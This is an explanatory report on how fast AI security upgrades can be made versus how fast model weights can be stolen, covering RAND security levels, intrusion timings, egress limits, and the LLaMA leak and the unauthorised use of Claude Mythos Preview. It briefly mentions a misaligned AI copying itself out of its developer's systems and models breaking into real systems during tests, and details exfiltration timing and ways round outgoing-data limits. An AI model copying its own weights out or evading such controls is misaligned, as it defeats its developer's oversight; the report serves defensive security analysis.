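# How long AI security upgrades take and how fast model weights can be stolen after an unexpected capability jump

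## Model weights, security levels and the two durations compared

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and customers send requests to those servers over the internet. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the company.

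Developers try to match the protection of their weights to what a model can do. That protection falls short when a model turns out to be much more capable than the security plan allowed for, which is called a capability jump. The developer can then raise its security, but this takes weeks, months or years. Meanwhile, an attacker can try to steal the weights, and copying them, the last step of a theft, can take hours. A developer can safely wait for proof of a model's abilities before protecting it only if the security upgrade would be finished before an attacker could steal the weights.

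### Why a copy is enough

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs computers and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because more employees work with it, and a thief might work it out from the weights themselves.

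Stolen research ideas are worth less to most thieves than stolen model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study, that a thief needs computing power, data and engineers to apply a training method but can use a weight file immediately.

A thief who steals a model's weights can escape the developer's restrictions. Some restrictions depend on the developer controlling access to the model, which lets it monitor how customers use the model and close accounts. For example, CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do so because Claude runs on systems it oversees. Other restrictions are part of the weights,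 because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy would still have these restrictions, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and distribute the unrestricted model at scale.

A developer cannot recover stolen weights or cancel them as it could a stolen password. The theft may go unnoticed because the original stays in place, and the thief can make further copies on machines the developer will never see. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, presumably because it does not count leaks of weights that a developer had already shared with outsiders. A security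 upgrade that takes effect even one day after a theft protects only the developer's later models.

### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and gives each class a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should withstand attackers in the class with the same number.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
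|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
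| OC4: standard state operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND is more cautious about SL5 than about SL4. It says a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most standard state operations (OC4), while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones (OC5). The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

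The time column shows how long an attacker can keep trying, not how soon the attacker will succeed, and RAND sets no period for which a defence must hold. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, does set one. It says a developer reaches a security level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. A definition with a set period is more useful for comparing theft and upgrade times, because protection that holds for two months is enough if the upgrade takes six weeks but far too little if it takes a year.

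Every level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied thoroughly. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff log in with hardware security keys, and outside specialists test the defences. At SL3 the developer also closes off routes to the weights, lets authorised staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and runs a programme to detect insider threats.

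SL4 shifts trust from software to hardware. A physical device limits how fast data can leave the weight storage (an egress limit), and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs by using the chip to shield them even from the rest of the machine. SL5 keeps weights that are not serving customers on a network with no outside connection. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and the developer makes critical hardware and software itself or buys it from an extremely reliable source. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

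Higher security levels take longer to reach, since a company can change its login rules far faster than it can rebuild a data centre. RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that developers cannot retrofit the slowest ones at short notice.

### How firm the levels are

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people (31, according to the study's conclusion): six national security officials, six information security experts from industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers listed 38 ways to get at weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins, and searched for real attacks that had used them. The experts then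 scored each method's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, and debated the scores in workshops. If a method scored above 1 for any class, the researchers assigned the defence against it to the security level for the weakest such class.

Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. A developer at SL3 therefore has no reason to have prepared for these methods, and may have to build defenses against them from scratch when upgrading to SL4 or SL5.

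The scores are rough. Most experts commented on a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The experts also had to assume the victim had the defences of an average technology company, so the scores do not show how a state would fare against a company that has already hardened its systems.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over the details of SL3, but they disagreed about whether the higher levels made sense at all. Some held that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, in which case a developer at SL3 can skip the slowest upgrades. Others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case those upgrades add little protection against the strongest states. RAND's benchmarks lie between these extremes. The public record cannot settle the disagreement, since several of the national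 security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Experts disagreed about two measures that affect how long theft takes. Some considered egress limits an extremely useful way to prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and harmful to that work. These limits are the most direct way to slow the copying itself. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to lengthen covert copying from minutes and hours to days and years as a system moves from SL3 to SL4. The second dispute was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts wanted the number cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. An attacker can bribe or impersonate anyone with access, so a smaller group should make it slower to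 get in.

The experts agreed much more about insiders, whom they generally considered a significant risk, and about confidential computing as the next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND concluded at the time that SL5 was not yet possible, but its later report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for SL5 buildings that only run finished models, with one-way data links and fixed software.

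### Where leading developers stand

Developers do not announce their security level, so the public figures are outsiders' estimates. In April 2025 Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 and thought Google might have reached SL3. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies could work with the weights in their daily research, which made insiders hard to guard against. A month later Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on SL5, estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

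The most recent estimate, in the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts leading companies broadly at SL3 with some SL4 measures in place. Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth, but it enforces the limit in the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. Taken together, the estimates suggest a rise of about one level in a year. This is a weak measure of how fast companies improve, because different people made the estimates without inside access or a common test. Developers also differ widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

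If the 2026 estimate is right, leading companies have defences designed to stop criminals and insiders. If a capability jump made a model worth a serious effort by a state to steal it, those defences would be at least one security level too low.

### Five moments and a race

After a capability jump, the order of five moments decides whether the weights stay safe:

1. The model becomes more valuable than its protection was designed for.
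2. The developer learns this.
3. Outsiders learn it.
4. The developer decides on an upgrade.
5. The upgrade works.

Upgrade latency runs from the fourth moment to the fifth. The exposure window runs from the first to the fifth, so it also includes the time the developer takes to discover the jump and decide on the upgrade. Theft time starts at the third moment and covers the time a particular attacker takes to notice the news and pick the model as a target, gain access to the weights, and copy them. The order of the moments can vary. Outsiders may learn of the jump from a leak before the developer has decided anything, and a cautious developer may decide on the upgrade before the jump happens.

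The following example uses invented figures to show the arithmetic.

| Day | Developer | Attacker outside | Intruder already inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model gains the new ability | | |
| 14 | Tests reveal it | | Reads the test results |
| 15 | | | Finishes copying |
| 21 | Decides on an upgrade | | |
| 30 | Announces the model | News becomes available | |
| 40 | | Picks the model as a target | |
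| 100 | | Gains access | |
| 101 | | Finishes copying | |
| 111 | Upgrade works | | |

Here the upgrade latency is 90 days and the exposure window is 111 days. The outside attacker needs 71 days to steal the weights, including one day of copying, and succeeds ten days before the upgrade is complete. If the developer could complete the upgrade in 60 days, it would finish on day 81, well before the theft. Delaying the announcement by two weeks would also prevent this theft. Neither change would stop the intruder who was already inside and has had the weights since day 15.

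That intruder needs only the last of the three steps. Someone who routinely copies every new model would not wait for the test results and could finish on day 1, before the developer knew there was anything to protect. Only security already in place when the model gains its ability can stop such a theft. An emergency measure that takes effect within hours of the first test might stop the slower intruder in the example.

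Nobody knows how common such intruders are at AI companies. RAND reports that most advanced persistent threats, the skilled and patient groups that usually work for states, stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Under its SL3 benchmark, developers should assume that attackers have access nobody expected. If discovery usually takes years, finding no intruder is weak evidence that a laboratory is safe, though none of this proves that a state has access to any particular laboratory's systems.

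An employee can be in the same position without breaking in. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel plans. The charges are unproven and do not concern weights, but as alleged, his job already gave him access to the building and internal tools that an outside attacker could spend months gaining. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems as a distinct kind of insider.

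### Why the developer may learn late

The 14 days between the jump and its discovery in the example could easily be longer. A developer first tests a model during training, when it is unfinished, and tests it most fully afterwards, but the weights are on its machines the whole time. RAND therefore lists training among the settings in which weights need protection, and mentions the option of applying strong measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed.

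Models that companies build only for internal use may never go through pre-release tests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions such models, including versions without safety training and versions tuned to bring out dangerous abilities for research. These models could be worth more to a thief than the public product.

A model can also become more capable after its tests, with no new pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two routes. Further training of a finished model can produce large gains at low cost. Better prompting, or scaffolding (software that lets the model work in steps and use tools), gets more out of the model without changing its weights. A test result therefore shows what the testers got out of the model with the methods they had, and the first of the five moments can arrive months after a model has passed. A copy stolen when the model seemed unremarkable also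 improves with every new technique the thieves can apply to it.

The term "jump" is disputed. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* holds that the impressive results of recent models continue long-term trends rather than reflect a sudden leap. It cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within about a year. But steady progress can still create a security problem if a model's capabilities outgrow those its developer's security plan assumed. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a UK government assessment that capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that pace they would double three times during a one-year upgrade, and a developer that had planned for one doubling would face a jump even though the trend was predictable. Predictable progress does let the developer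 decide on an upgrade from a forecast, before any test has shown the need.

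## How quickly intruders copy data, and how long a model takes to copy

A thief who has picked a model as a target needs time to reach the weights and then to copy them. There is no confirmed theft of weights to time, so the best evidence on how long it takes to reach them comes from break-ins at ordinary companies. Incident responders, the specialists whom victims call after an attack, publish timings of these break-ins every year. The copying time can be calculated from the size of the model and the speed of the connection.

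### From break-in to discovery

Three security companies publish the most useful timings. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Google's Mandiant draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations that the company carried out in 2025. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 cases that its response team, Unit 42, handled between October 2024 and September 2025. The victims ranged from firms with fewer than 50 staff to organisations with more than 100,000, and about 65% had their headquarters in the United States. CrowdStrike (2026) tracks more than 280 named groups of attackers.

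All three companies measure from when an intruder first gets into any part of the victim's network, but they stop measuring at different points.

| The clock stops when | Measured by | Typical case | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder spreads to other machines | CrowdStrike | 29 minutes (average, criminals only) | Fastest: 27 seconds |
| The intruder has stolen data | Palo Alto Networks | 2 days (median) | Fastest quarter: 72 minutes; under an hour in 22% of cases |
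| Someone discovers the break-in | Mandiant | 14 days (median) | Espionage: 122 days (median) |

The typical thief therefore seems to finish well before anyone notices, although the two-day and 14-day medians come from different sets of victims. Some are much faster. In one case CrowdStrike describes, data began to leave within four minutes of the break-in.

Criminals also got faster between 2024 and 2025. The fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases had taken 285 minutes a year earlier, and CrowdStrike found that criminals spread through networks 65% faster. Over the same period, the median time to discover an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes this mainly to spies and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. The IT workers also stayed a median of 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point that the US government links to Chinese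 state hackers, lasted 393 days on average.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which carries out the main attack. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the groups now cooperate directly, and the first installs the second's tools during the break-in. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that only 9% of the 2025 investigations followed this pattern. The 22 seconds cover only the transfer of access between criminals, before any data is stolen.

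All three companies sell defences, so they have a commercial reason to put their most alarming figures first. The title of Palo Alto Networks' announcement of its full study, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), includes "Attacks Now 4x Faster". That describes the fastest quarter of cases, while the median time was still two days. Unit 42 acknowledges that it gave extra weight to cases that reveal new trends, and that its clients are increasingly large organisations with more mature security.

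### What the timings leave out

The times in the incident reports leave out how long an attacker spends choosing a victim and finding a way in, which could be the longest part of an attack on a well-defended company. RAND's attacker classes allow a year for a standard state operation, and the reports don't show how much of that year a state would need.

Unit 42's measurement may also end too early to show how long stealing model weights would take. It ends at the first confirmed theft of any data, and most companies have plenty of data that is easier to reach than an AI developer's weights. An intruder who steals a customer database within two days might need weeks to reach a model from the same starting point. On the other hand, a state could send far more capable people than the criminals behind most of these cases, and they might work faster. The two-day median is therefore a reasonable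 guess for criminals at an ordinary company, but a weak guide to other attacks.

Criminals who want a ransom gain from speed, because they earn nothing until the victim knows about the attack. Spies gain from staying hidden, and a state that wants every new model has good reason to stay after copying the first. The 122-day median for espionage therefore measures how long spies stayed before someone found them, not how long they needed to steal anything.

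The largest gap in the data is thefts that nobody discovered. In Mandiant's investigations, victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, heard from an outside party 34% of the time, and heard from the attackers 14% of the time. Extortionists usually have to tell their victims about the theft, but someone who steals weights to use them has no reason to, so a developer could not count on such a warning.

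A developer that discovers an intrusion might still never learn whether its weights were stolen. Many companies keep their activity logs for 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that after an intrusion of nearly 400 days, such a company cannot tell how the attackers got in or everything they did.

Most AI companies also have no duty to report security incidents, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the AI policy think tank IAPS. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no link to a foreign government. AI developers' absence from the published timings is therefore weak evidence that attackers have left them alone.

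### Flaws that attackers use before a fix exists

An attacker can find a way in faster by exploiting a flaw in the victim's software. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began this way. Mandiant's figure is 32%, and Unit 42's is 22%, the same as its figure for phishing.

Responders used to measure how many days after the release of a fix attackers began exploiting a flaw, but Kutscher estimates that in 2025 they began an average of seven days before the fix existed. CrowdStrike reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before they were publicly disclosed. That percentage presumably covers only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, since most never are. Palo Alto Networks found that attackers start scanning the internet for vulnerable machines within 15 minutes of a flaw's announcement.

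Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that companies needed a median of 43 days to fix a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. The roughly 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38%. Verizon blames the growing number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Qualys, a security company that sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, contributed much of the evidence. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than one billion repair records from four annual editions of the study.

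Simple mistakes can last even longer than software flaws. Companies took close to eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and wrongly set permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts, even though they could fix them by changing settings, without building or buying anything.

An AI developer can do better than these averages if it keeps the weights on a few machines and repairs those first. But fast repairs don't help against a flaw that has no fix. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws at any time, and it counts 21 serious flaws reported over nine years in OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the world's internet traffic. A state that learned of a valuable new model might already have a way into its developer's network and not need to search for one. The developer would then have to rely on the layers of defence behind the flawed one.

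### Whether AI makes break-ins faster

The security companies disagree about how much of the recent speed-up comes from AI. Palo Alto Networks gives AI much of the credit, and in a simulated attack, its team used AI to cut the time from break-in to data theft to 25 minutes. Mandiant's Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human error and poorly run systems.

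These views are compatible. An attacker may get in because a company left an old account open, and then use AI to search the network faster. Preventable gaps made the intrusion easier in more than 90% of Unit 42's cases. Incident records are also a poor measure of AI's contribution, because attackers do much of their preparation on their own machines, where Unit 42 concedes that it cannot see them. The records can also mislead. Anyone who did not know that criminal groups had changed how they cooperate would mistake the 22-second hand-off for the work of AI.

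The data are also old by the standards of AI. Verizon claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours, but its breach data end in October 2025. Help Net Security points out that this was before attackers' use of AI to find flaws surged. The annual reports therefore contain almost no information about the models of 2026.

Simulated attacks avoid some of these problems, because testers can give a model the same task that a person has done and compare the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It would take a person about 20 hours, which gives a rough idea of the hands-on work such an attack involves. If a model did this work in two hours, the 18 hours saved would be a large part of the two days a typical intruder takes to steal data, but less than 1%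 of the 122 days a typical spy stays hidden. A faster attack would therefore do the most harm to a developer that relies on detecting intruders soon after they get in.

AI could matter more by increasing the number of capable attackers. A standard state operation in RAND's scheme involves 100 people, which limits how many operations a country can run. If models did much of the work of those people, the same country could attack more companies at once, and smaller groups could attempt what only states can do now. Unit 42 already sees criminals use AI to probe hundreds of targets in parallel and then concentrate on the weakest. A developer whose model had just become valuable would then face more attackers at the same time, and its weights would be safe only until the fastest of them succeeded.

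### Copying a terabyte

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the connection speed. Its size is the number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the storage each one takes. A model with one trillion parameters fills one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each, which stores the numbers more precisely. RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of leading models reach terabytes, and cited an estimate in that range for GPT-4.

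Connection speeds are measured in bits per second. A byte has eight bits, so one terabyte is eight trillion bits. A line that carries 10 billion bits (10 gigabits) a second can move a terabyte in 800 seconds.

| Connection or limit | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 44 hours |
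| Limit of 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 200 days |
| Limit of 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 2,000 days |

The first three rows assume that the thief can use the connection's full capacity and that nobody interrupts the transfer. Someone trying to stay unnoticed would probably go more slowly. IAPS regards weights as unusually easy to defend because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, as they could a research idea, and a file that large is hard to move without attracting attention.

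Without a limit, though, copying adds little time to a theft. Even at 100 megabits a second, a speed many homes have, a thief could take one terabyte in less than a day. An upgrade that takes weeks cannot be finished in time to stop a transfer already under way. A developer that noticed the transfer at once could still cut the connection, but the typical victim in Mandiant's data took 14 days to notice the intruder.

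### What a limit on outgoing data can achieve

An egress limit makes copying the longest part of a theft instead of the shortest. A limit of one gigabyte a day is about 93 kilobits a second, roughly a thousandth of the speed of the 100-megabit line. It would apply equally to a careless criminal and the most skilled intelligence service, as long as neither could bypass or disable it. SL4 requires a physical device to enforce the limit because an intruder who controls the network could change a software setting.

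A developer can work out a daily limit on outgoing data from the delay it wants. With a limit of about 11 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take at least 90 days, the length of the upgrade in the earlier invented example. The limit would need to be about 8 gigabytes a day for copying to outlast the median stay of discovered spies, 122 days, and about 2.5 gigabytes a day to outlast the 393-day average in the BRICKSTORM cases. Half of the discovered spies stayed longer than 122 days, so a careful developer would choose a limit well below 8 gigabytes a day.

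The limit delays the theft, but someone still has to find the intruder. If nobody looks, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day only postpones the loss by 100 days. A longer delay makes the stolen model less current, and a thief who needed 1,000 days would end up with one that was almost three years out of date. That protects the developer's commercial lead better than it protects the public, because a model that could help someone build a weapon could still do so three years later.

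RAND's experts were split on egress limits, partly over how much the limits would disrupt legitimate work. Their disputes over SL4 and SL5 were sharpest for measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration.

How much a limit on outgoing data slows a thief depends partly on how the company uses the model. One gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens of text, at four bytes per token, so a limit at that level would barely affect a small team testing an unreleased model. A popular public service needs a much higher limit. Suppose it sends its customers 100 billion tokens a day, or 400 gigabytes, and the developer sets the limit at 500 gigabytes a day. A thief who used only the spare 100 gigabytes each day could copy a one-terabyte model in ten days. A thief who used the entire allowance would need two days, but customers would stop receiving answers and the developer would soon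 look for the cause.

With these invented numbers, the same measure delays a theft by years for an unreleased model but by days for a busy product. The supporters' case is therefore strongest just after training, when few people use the model and its abilities may still be unknown. The critics' case gets stronger once millions of people depend on the model, or when researchers need to move its weights between data centres, because a legitimate transfer involves as much data as a theft.

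Under the same transfer limit, a model twice as large takes twice as long to steal. RAND expected leading models to grow substantially, which would lengthen the delay. A developer that fits the same abilities into a smaller model would have to tighten the limit to keep the same protection.

An egress limit also protects only the copies of the weights behind it. RAND warns that weights remain open to theft if less secure copies exist elsewhere, however good the other defences are. The limit has to cover every connection out of the data centre, including the separate networks that staff use to manage the machines. It doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, so RAND's SL5 rules would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

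## LLaMA in 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: how soon outsiders got in

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. About a week later someone put them online for anyone to download. In April 2026 Anthropic let selected organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview without giving them the weights, and a group of outsiders was reportedly using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. In both cases the outsiders got in through access that the developer had given to someone else, and as far as anyone has reported, nobody broke through either company's own defences.

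### The LLaMA leak

LLaMA was a family of models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. At the time, companies such as Google and OpenAI let people use their newest models only through websites and programming interfaces, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta instead sent out the weights so that researchers could study and adapt the models. Researchers, government officials and members of civil society could apply, and CyberScoop reported that Meta approved them case by case.

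| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and invites requests for access |
| 3 March | Someone posts a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board |
| Following days | The files spread, and users ask Meta to add the link to its own LLaMA page |
| Later in March | Meta sends takedown notices |
| 6 June | Two US senators write to Meta about the leak |

Users announced the leak on Meta's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, apparently to mock the application process, so Meta could learn of it without an investigation. A Meta spokesperson responded that the company shares such models with researchers to help evaluate them. Several days after the leak, Analytics India Magazine found the files still available and no sign of action by Meta. It also reported that the leaker had left an identifying code in the files, which might help Meta trace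 the leaker but not recover the files.

Takedown notices could not recover the weights either. They were shared by torrent, which means people downloaded pieces of the files from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta could ask websites to remove links or copies, and it sent GitHub a notice over a tool for downloading the weights. But everyone who had already downloaded the files still had them and could share them again.

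Downloading was also quick. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model is 130 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in about three hours. A takedown notice sent the next morning would have been too late to stop the first downloaders, and 4chan users soon claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal blamed Meta's screening. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) quotes their complaint that the model was available to anyone, "without monitoring or oversight". Stricter screening would have made a leak less likely, but it would not have given Meta any more control after one.

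The leak is better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how much harm they do. LLaMA was weak by today's standards. Meta probably didn't fear serious harm from the leak, since in July 2023 it released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted them.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. The largest concern was hacking. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises the company's account that, in tests, the model found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working attacks, one of which combined four browser flaws, a task that would normally take experts months. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training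 could ask for an attack in the evening and have one by morning.

These claims came from the company selling the model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called its promotion "fear-based marketing". But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, so at least some of the ability was real.

"Striking leap" describes a large improvement, which a developer can still foresee. Anthropic's rules, however, set no level of hacking skill at which the company had to improve its security. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive hacking is not one of the four threats in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the most serious risks from its models. Even in August 2026, offensive hacking had no formal rating or threshold.

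Anthropic withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It named 12 launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave about 40 other organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems.

### How outsiders came to use Mythos Preview

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 7 April | A security lapse at Anthropic reveals that the model exists |
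| 7 April | Anthropic announces the restricted release, and outsiders start using the model |
| 21 April | Bloomberg reports the outsiders' access, and Anthropic says it is investigating |
| Late April | Anthropic has not said whether it has cut the group off |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to switch off two later models for all customers |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes security changes made after other incidents |

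The outsiders belonged to a private online channel that collected information about unreleased AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's access with information from an earlier breach at another company to work out where to find Mythos Preview.

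Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relies on documents and one anonymous source. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that they could use the model. The evidence that they got in on 7 April and did nothing harmful is weaker because it depends largely on their own account. They reportedly stuck to harmless tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them.

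Anthropic knew about the unauthorised access by 21 April at the latest, two weeks after the first reported use. It said it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's environment, which does not show whether its own monitoring had found anything earlier. AI Chief reported that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik thought Anthropic should have been able to spot the group, because it can log and track how people use its models.

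That may be harder than it sounds, because someone using a contractor's account for simple tasks looks much like a contractor at work. Contractors also use Anthropic's models a great deal, as the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* suggests. Still, a newly announced model with few approved users should be easier to monitor than other models.

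In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group had lost access, or whether it had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published answers since. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), responds to different incidents, in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. Three of those incidents also began in a third party's misconfigured environment.

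### Using a model and having its weights

The people who downloaded LLaMA had its weights, whereas the Mythos group could send requests to a model on someone else's computers and read the answers. Nobody has reported that the group copied any weights. At the start of its investigation, Anthropic said it had found no sign that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. That is weaker evidence than the findings of a completed investigation would be.

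| | LLaMA | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders obtained | The weights | Use of the model |
| Could they run it on their own machines? | Yes | No |
| Could the developer see what they did with it? | No | In principle, through its logs |
| Could the developer end their access? | No | Yes, once it had identified the accounts |

Anthropic can quickly withdraw a model it still controls. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, a later version of Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking. Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the company switched both off for every customer, and it had done so by the next day. Anthropic could also choose who kept access to the older model. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have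 access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco, could still use Mythos Preview. Meta could not have withdrawn LLaMA or chosen who kept access to it after 3 March 2023.

Unauthorised use can still do lasting damage. If the group had asked Mythos Preview to find software flaws, it would have kept the answers after losing access and could have used them until someone fixed the flaws. An outsider can also use a model's answers to train another model to imitate it, a method called distillation. The copy is usually weaker, and training it takes many answers, so the developer has a chance to notice the volume of requests. Nobody has reported that the Mythos group tried distillation.

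Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, but if it is true, the weakness affected more than one product.

### What the two cases say about theft time

LLaMA went from restricted release to public download in about a week. That is little help in estimating how long it takes to steal weights, because Meta had already delivered them to the leaker or to someone the leaker knew, and the week measures only how long one recipient's copy took to become public. A recipient could have passed the weights on for private use on the first day, and Meta might never have known. A limit on outgoing data would not have prevented the leak, because Meta was sending the weights out on purpose.

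The Mythos group was faster, but it gained only use of the model, not its weights. In the invented example used earlier, an outside attacker needed ten days to pick the model as a target and another 60 to gain access to the weights. By its own account, the group picked its target and started using the model within a day. To reach the weights, it would still have had to get from the contractor's environment into the systems that hold them, and there is no evidence about how long that would have taken. The incident is a reason to expect the first attempts immediately, but it does not show that anyone could steal such a model's weights within a day.

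The same-day access also relied on earlier preparation. The contractor's employee already had a job with access, the data from the other company's breach had already leaked, and the group was already following unreleased models. The full effort may have taken months, mostly before outsiders knew the name Mythos Preview. A developer that counts from the day of its announcement would miss that earlier period.

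Neither episode required much skill. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the Mythos access "didn't require a sophisticated attack". In RAND's scheme, a person with a contractor's access resembles an insider (OC3). A state intelligence service could also use such a contractor, and would have more people and patience for the harder job of reaching the weights.

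### How many people had access

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, thought someone was bound to get in. He thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each addition made misuse more likely.

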